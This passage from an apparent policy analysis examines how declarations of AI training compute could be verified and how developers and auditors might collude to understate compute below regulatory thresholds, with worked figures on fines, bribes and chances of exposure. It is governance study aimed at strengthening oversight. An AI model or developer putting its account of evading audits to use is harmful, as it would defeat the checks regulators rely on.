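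In California, the public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors there will therefore risk more by making a false report than they would under the Illinois act alone. But California does not plan to repeat their measurements, so it will depend on complaints to discover false reports, and colluding parties don't complain about each other.

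### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump said the companies were agreeing to "self-police" (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*).

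Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- technical controls on its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also tests them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and whether models behave as intended. They don't mention training compute, the auditor's fees or what records the auditor may see.

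Reporting to a board committee has some value, because an auditor who can go over an engineering manager's head is harder to silence if the manager wants to hide a problem. But the committee is still part of the company. Under the accord, the auditor reports to directors whose company may benefit from the false figure, whereas an inspector in an import programme reports to a government that is losing duty.

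The accord probably won't replace the Illinois audits, because it is voluntary. Illinois lets developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own only if that rule requires independent audits at least as strict. The signatories did acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later, and a federal law with strict enough audits could qualify.

### A proposal for deeper audits

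Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that go much further than these laws require. Auditors would have secure access to a model's internal workings, its training process, and the company's governance records and staff. They would also see compute allocation, meaning how the company divides its chips among jobs, which would give them a better chance of noticing that the declaration for a training run left out a second cluster.

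They would let auditors check the company's claims, which could include a compute figure, as well as its practices. But their four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. An auditor could cover all four without calculating the training compute, unless the audit's terms specifically included it.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. At Level 1, the best that auditors currently do, they work for a limited time, mostly on a particular system, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, they would use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. At Level 4, they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

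They recommend Level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. For compute, the levels differ most when a developer has invented a consistent set of figures. An auditor at Level 1 would probably accept the figures. An auditor at Level 2 is more likely to find a record that contradicts them, but can't promise that no such record exists. Only Level 4 would provide that assurance, and it would probably need kinds of technical evidence that researchers are still developing.

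The proposal has stronger independence rules than the Illinois act. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers, and people moving between the two in either direction would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want people to urgently explore "alternative payment models" that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Central payment, as in Gujarat, is one possibility. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, so it has a way to collect money for a central pool if its legislature wants one.

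They also want audit conclusions to expire when circumstances change. This would suit compute declarations, since a developer may resume training after the audit.

Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason for a little caution about the paper's optimism. But some of its recommendations, such as cooling-off periods and oversight of auditors, would restrict auditors and make their work less profitable.

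### Reviews of a company's own rules

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in 2025, proposes a narrower review, in which an outside party would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The reviewer would need to know the training compute only if the framework mentioned it, for example by requiring extra tests whenever compute rose fourfold.

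The paper lets companies choose between "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" reviews. It treats the choice of reviewer as an open question with several plausible answers and does not propose that a regulator assign one. It lists cost as a burden on the company, which implies that the company would pay. The other drawbacks it lists are security risks and damage to the company's reputation, and it suggests borrowing practices from other industries to reduce them. The risk to reputation may also discourage companies from choosing a strict reviewer.

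### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some developers have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to having them without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI.

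An embedded evaluator could watch a training run instead of relying on its records. They could see how many chips are in use and ask about a second cluster while it is still running. But they would need permission to see the computing schedule, and an evaluator hired to test models for dangerous behaviour may not get it.

Because the commitments are voluntary, each developer can choose its evaluators and set their terms, unless it delegates that power. A government could choose instead. On 18 September, Newsom ordered California officials to work with national experts on whether to place independent verification organisations inside leading AI companies. According to Mondaq, their recommendations are due by 16 November 2026 and must also cover independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The listed subjects don't include training compute,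 but officials could add it to an embedded evaluator's duties. They would also have to decide whether the state or the developer picks the evaluator, and who pays.

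## How exposed would a compute verifier be to collusion?

Nobody has yet studied a verifier of compute declarations at work, so any estimate of the collusion risk has to combine theory with what is known about the AI industry. To see which quantities matter, suppose a developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% above the EU threshold, but declares 9.9 × 10^24. If an audit firm confirms the declared figure, the developer saves €20 million in safety tests, security work and staff.

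### The collusion condition for a training run

The developer's turnover is €2 billion, so the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of that, or €60 million (*D*), for supplying a false figure. If exposed, the audit firm loses €7 million (*V*) in penalties and future work. With *G* at €20 million, the collusion condition implies that the two can agree on a bribe if the chance of exposure is below 20 / (60 + 7), or about 30 per cent.

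If the developer chooses its own verifier, the verifier may also lose future fees by reporting honestly. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a multi-month audit costs $1 million or more, so five more yearly audits might be worth €5 million. If *L* is €5 million, the chance of exposure must be above 37 per cent to deter the pair from colluding.

The table shows the chance of exposure that deters collusion for different developers.

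| Developer's turnover | Fees lost by honesty | With the maximum fine | With a tenth of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €2 billion | None | Above 30% | No chance is high enough |
| €2 billion | €5 million | Above 37% | No chance is high enough |
| €20 billion | None | Above 3% | Above 30% |
| Under €500 million | None | Above 91% | No chance is high enough |

The last column matters because authorities rarely impose maximum fines. If the €2 billion developer expects to pay only €6 million, the pair risk €13 million to gain €20 million, and would lie even if they were certain to be caught. Exposure might also force the developer to spend the €20 million it had saved. That would raise *D* to €26 million and lower the chance of detection needed to deter them to 61 per cent, which is still very high.

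Small developers are the hardest to deter. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and a start-up may not have that much money to pay. Small developers are probably also more likely to be training their first model near the threshold.

Raising the developer's penalty deters collusion more than raising the verifier's. Doubling the audit firm's €7 million loss lowers the chance of exposure needed to deter collusion only from 30 to 27 per cent, while doubling the developer's fine lowers it to 16 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the firm's expected loss is €700,000 and the developer would pay up to €14 million for the false report, so the developer can easily compensate the firm for its risk.

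But, as with the maize, a heavy fine can backfire if the developer files the false figure before the verifier checks it. The verifier's silence then saves the developer €80 million, more than the €67 million the pair could lose. The authority could avoid this by having the verifier check the figure before the developer files it, or by setting a much lower fine when the verifier reports the falsehood. If the fine is €6 million when the verifier reports it, and €60 million when the pair conceal it and someone else finds out, a 39 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter collusion.

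### Ten clients and a few hundred experts

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Some developers have several, so perhaps ten developers would need a verifier. Brundage and colleagues report that other industries typically worry about an auditor's independence once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. With ten equal clients, that limit is hard to meet:

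| Audit firms sharing the work | Clients per firm | Fees from each client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% |

Only a monopoly would stay within the limit, and an authority can't credibly threaten to dismiss the only verifier it has. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that verifiers could also serve smaller AI companies and do other work. But if that other work is consulting for the same ten developers, it gives them another way to pay for a favourable report.

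There are also few experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI from outside the companies. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's government-run AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Many experts own shares in AI developers, and former employees of a private company can't always sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in a company they audit, but let other shareholders help if they disclose their holdings.

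A future job may tempt an auditor more than shares would. If an auditor owns €1 million of a developer's shares and an honest report would lower the price by 3 per cent, the auditor would lose €30,000 by reporting honestly. A job with the developer that paid €300,000 a year more than the auditor's current one would bring in that much extra in five or six weeks.

Compute verifiers could come from a larger pool than safety evaluators. Checking chip-hours and electricity bills resembles work that data-centre engineers and accountants already do, and most of them have never worked for an AI developer. They would still need help from someone who understands large training runs.

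*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. For example, an evaluator who wants AI development to slow down might be too ready to believe that a training run was over the threshold.

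A verifier that charges nothing can still have a large *L*, because it may depend on developers for access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets this access, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing it or facing legal threats. For a non-profit that exists to study the most advanced models, losing access could be worse than losing a fee.

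### Cloud companies that own shares in their customers

A cloud company's records could expose a false compute figure, but the largest cloud companies have invested heavily in the leading developers. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies received significant equity, some revenue-sharing rights and, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

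These ties have since grown. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing projects that Amazon will own 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent, generally without votes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports. (An earlier report, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, gave a 12 per cent cap on Amazon's stake.)

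If the cloud company owns a stake in the developer, it shares the gain from a successful lie without being bribed. With a 15 per cent stake in the hypothetical developer, the lie would be worth €3 million to it and the maximum fine would cost it €9 million, so it would have the same incentives as the developer on a smaller scale.

Future business probably matters more than the shares. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). If an honest report led OpenAI to withdraw one-thousandth of that, Microsoft would lose $24 million a year, more than the invented developer's whole saving. OpenAI can now threaten to withdraw business more credibly because it has been free to sell its products through any cloud company since April 2026 and has signed computing deals with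 several of Microsoft's rivals.

Long contracts reduce this danger. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon would therefore keep that money even if it reported honestly. Anthropic could still punish Amazon by buying any additional capacity elsewhere.

Cloud companies also have reasons to report their customers. Anthropic's filing describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google might benefit if a rival model had to meet stricter safety duties. But a competitor that wants to burden its rival is a poor judge of ambiguous records, so an authority should ask it for raw data rather than an opinion.

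An authority could weaken both the threats and the temptations by making every cloud company submit the same automatic record for every large customer. The developer couldn't blame Microsoft for choosing to report it, and the account manager who depends on the developer's business wouldn't decide what to send. This rule wouldn't help with Google's own models, which it trains in its own data centres.

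### Secrecy and small numbers

Each additional person who rechecks a developer's records could leak them. Brundage and colleagues note that companies may also worry about sharing an auditor with competitors. A developer can therefore have legitimate reasons to object to backchecks, and an authority can't easily tell whether the developer is protecting trade secrets or hiding a false compute total.

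Outsiders have had limited access even when a developer invited them in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's AI agents after the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, but couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They were studying behaviour rather than compute, but someone rechecking a training run would need at least as much data.

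Bias is hard to detect statistically when there are few declarations to check. Suppose honest verifiers' figures have a standard deviation of 15 per cent around the true total, and a colluding verifier lowers every figure by 10 per cent. Even if backchecks are perfectly accurate, the authority needs about nine of them on that verifier before the average gap between its figures and the backchecks is twice the standard error. If three firms share 20 declarations a year and the authority backchecks a fifth of them, this will take about seven years.

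A single backcheck may not prove misreporting. If it finds 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer in the example can say its estimate was within the 30 per cent error the Commission allows. If the authority can prove misreporting only half the time, it has to backcheck 60 per cent of declarations to create a 30 per cent chance of punishment.

### Evidence outside the verifier's control

Large training runs leave traces in electricity bills, cloud records and company accounts, but these are less useful for detecting a big developer's run near the threshold. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, while a run of 10^25 FLOP costs very roughly $7 million, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that. A start-up with a computing budget of $20 million would find it much harder to hide the same run, so traces work best against small companies, which fines deter least.

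Whistleblowers can raise the chance of exposure considerably. Suppose 20 employees know that the declared figure is false, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 33 per cent, which is enough to deter the €2 billion developer if it pays the maximum fine and its verifier loses no fees. If only five know, the chance is below 10 per cent. Colleagues influence one another, so the true chances could be lower.

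Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for people who reveal unaccounted compute, but only at their highest level of assurance. If the bounty were a tenth of a €60 million fine, each insider could earn €6 million by coming forward first. The developer might have to offer each of five insiders that much to keep quiet, or €30 million in total, which is more than it saves. The bounty is much less effective if the fine is small. It should be paid only for hard evidence, so that employees can't profit from invented accusations.

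Many developers have nothing to gain from understating their training compute because their models are too far above this threshold. To bring Llama 3.1 405B below it, Meta would have had to hide almost three-quarters of the compute.

This protection depends on where the threshold is. If the Commission keeps adjusting it to pick out the most advanced 10 to 20 models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, some developers will always be close to it. Erben and colleagues also warn that developers may time their projects around predictable reviews, or disclose information selectively to influence the new threshold.

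A limit on how much compute anyone may use would create a much stronger temptation to collude. If breaking the limit were worth €2 billion, the maximum fine on the €20 billion developer wouldn't deter collusion, even if exposure were certain. An authority would have to be able to stop the training run or the model's release. Research on verifying international AI agreements is mainly about this harder case.

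### Paying, assigning and rotating verifiers

Remedies used in trade and pollution auditing change the collusion condition by different amounts. This table starts with the €2 billion developer that can take €5 million in fees away from an honest verifier.

| Change | Chance of exposure that deters the pair |
| --- | --- |
| None | Above 37% |
| Central payment, but the developer still chooses | Above 37% |
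| Rotation, with two years of fees left to lose | Above 33% |
| Central payment and assignment by the authority | Above 30% |
| Doubling the verifier's loss | Above 34% |
| Doubling the developer's fine | Above 20% |

Paying verifiers from a central pool would be cheap. At €1 million per audit, auditing ten developers would cost €10 million a year. The authority shouldn't base each developer's levy on its declared compute, because that would give developers another reason to under-declare.

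Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators' funds, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of payment. They don't recommend one, since there is little evidence on how well each works. They see promise in insurers because insurers want accurate estimates of risk. A regulator's fund looks more suitable for a compute threshold, because an insurer has no obvious reason to care whether a training run was just above or just below 10^25 FLOP.

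The authority could assign verifiers by lottery, as in the Gujarat experiment, but a lottery can easily fail when there are few firms. If three firms are qualified, and one consults for the developer while another has just hired the developer's compute manager, only one is left. The developer must also vet the verifier's staff and give them secure computers, so it could reject a strict firm on security grounds. The authority should make the final decision on such objections. It should also have every developer vet every firm in advance. With three firms and ten developers, that would mean 30 arrangements rather than ten.

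Rotating verifiers does less to prevent collusion than it appears to. Gujarat's audit system was corrupt even though it limited how long a firm could audit the same plant. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of mandatory rotation for company auditors, but the accounting reforms of 2002 didn't include it. If three firms take turns verifying a developer for three years each, every firm gets the developer back after six years and has a reason to stay on good terms.

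Rotating individual auditors may be more practical. Charnock and colleagues suggest either rotating evaluators between reviews or having their findings checked by colleagues who don't work at the developer. They also recommend cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Cooling-off periods make recruitment harder, particularly when those competitors make up most of the industry. The authority could pay auditors while they wait. If five left each year on salaries of €300,000, a one-year wait would cost €1.5 million, much less than a second set of audits.

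### Measuring again

Backchecks are the most important remedy to keep, but they need a different design. In Gujarat, the researchers could sample many readings from many plants. With 20 declarations a year, the authority should instead sample within each training run, because a run on 8,000 chips for 60 days contains 480,000 chip-days.

If the developer has to falsify a tenth of these chip-days to get below the threshold, checking 30 at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. To do this, the authority needs a complete list of the chips and something independent to compare each entry with, such as a cloud company's log or a power reading.

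Redoing three out of ten full audits would cost about €3 million a year, and checking small samples from every run would probably cost less. The checkers should be people who don't hope to work for developers. Staff at a public supercomputing centre would be a good choice, because they understand large clusters and already have an employer. To protect trade secrets, the developer could leave an encrypted copy of its records with a third party, and the authority could open only the entries it had drawn for checking.

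Surprise visits are less useful for checking records than for checking pollution. Charnock and colleagues point out that such visits add little when the developer can't easily manipulate the evidence beforehand. With advance notice, a developer could alter an ordinary spreadsheet, but not a log that the chips signed during training. Surprise visits also take up developers' staff time and may require them to pause or modify training runs.

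A second verifier helps most if it is paid by someone other than the first verifier's payer. In trade, the inspection firm and customs could contradict each other. For compute, one team could work for the Commission and another for a government outside the EU that relies on the same declaration. If both teams have to join the lie, each would lose €7 million, and no fees are at stake, then the required chance of exposure falls from 30 to 27 per cent. The larger benefit is that the developer can't be sure of bribing both. A second team would cost another €10 million a year and double the number of outsiders who know the developer's secrets. If both teams hire from the same few hundred people, they may also be less independent than they appear from their contracts.

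With only ten declarants, authorities could afford to station inspectors permanently at each one, which would be absurd for most importers. Charnock and colleagues report that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and that a US bank regulator has a continuous presence at the largest banks. Two inspectors at each of ten developers would cost €6 million a year, assuming €300,000 per inspector, including expenses. Like embedded evaluators, they could watch a run as it happened, though working alongside a developer for years might make them sympathetic to it. The Commission would also need the cooperation of developers or governments outside the EU.

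### Liability for verifiers

Making verifiers pay for false reports has only a modest effect in the table, because the developer's fine is much larger than the verifier's loss. The effect is greater when the developer is a start-up, since its fine is small. With a €15 million fine, raising the verifier's loss from €7 million to €30 million lowers the required chance of exposure from 91 to 44 per cent. But a verifier with 20 staff may not have €30 million, and few organisations would enter the business if an honest mistake could ruin them.

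Liability should therefore apply to auditors who knowingly lie or never do the work. Charnock and colleagues recommend legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith, so that they don't soften their findings for fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues say that requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings has improved results in financial auditing. Signing takes almost no effort and makes it harder for an individual to shift blame to the firm.

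Verifiers also need an honest alternative to passing a developer that withholds records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting them report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that withholding information can't secure a pass. A colluding verifier could abuse this by reporting insufficient evidence to hide what it had found. The authority can prevent that by treating every such report as a reason for a full backcheck.

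### Is cargo the wrong comparison?

A sceptic could object that cargo inspection is a poor guide to AI verification. Customs inspectors handle thousands of routine shipments, often in countries with weak institutions. AI developers are few, famous and closely watched, and many people who evaluate their models chose the work because they worry about AI's dangers. Anyone can also reweigh a ship, whereas a figure for training compute depends partly on rules about what to count.

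Much of this is correct. We shouldn't expect assigning verifiers and backchecking their work to be as effective for compute as it was for pollution readings in Gujarat. Comparisons of trade statistics have no good equivalent for AI, and methods that need hundreds of declarations won't work with 20. Evidence on company auditors and credit-rating agencies may be more relevant, because they also have a limited number of large, complicated clients.

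But the collusion condition depends on what the parties gain, what they lose and how likely someone is to find out, and these matter for any declared quantity, not just cargo. Wealth and fame didn't prevent the failures at the credit-rating agencies. If anything, the difficulty of defining compute makes collusion easier, because the parties can present a false figure as a different reading of the rules.

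The character of today's evaluators is a better reason for optimism. Many would probably refuse a bribe that the condition predicts they would accept. But an evaluator who believes their presence makes a developer safer may, with good intentions, let a doubtful figure pass to keep their access. If checking compute becomes a legal requirement, it will also attract firms that only want the fees.
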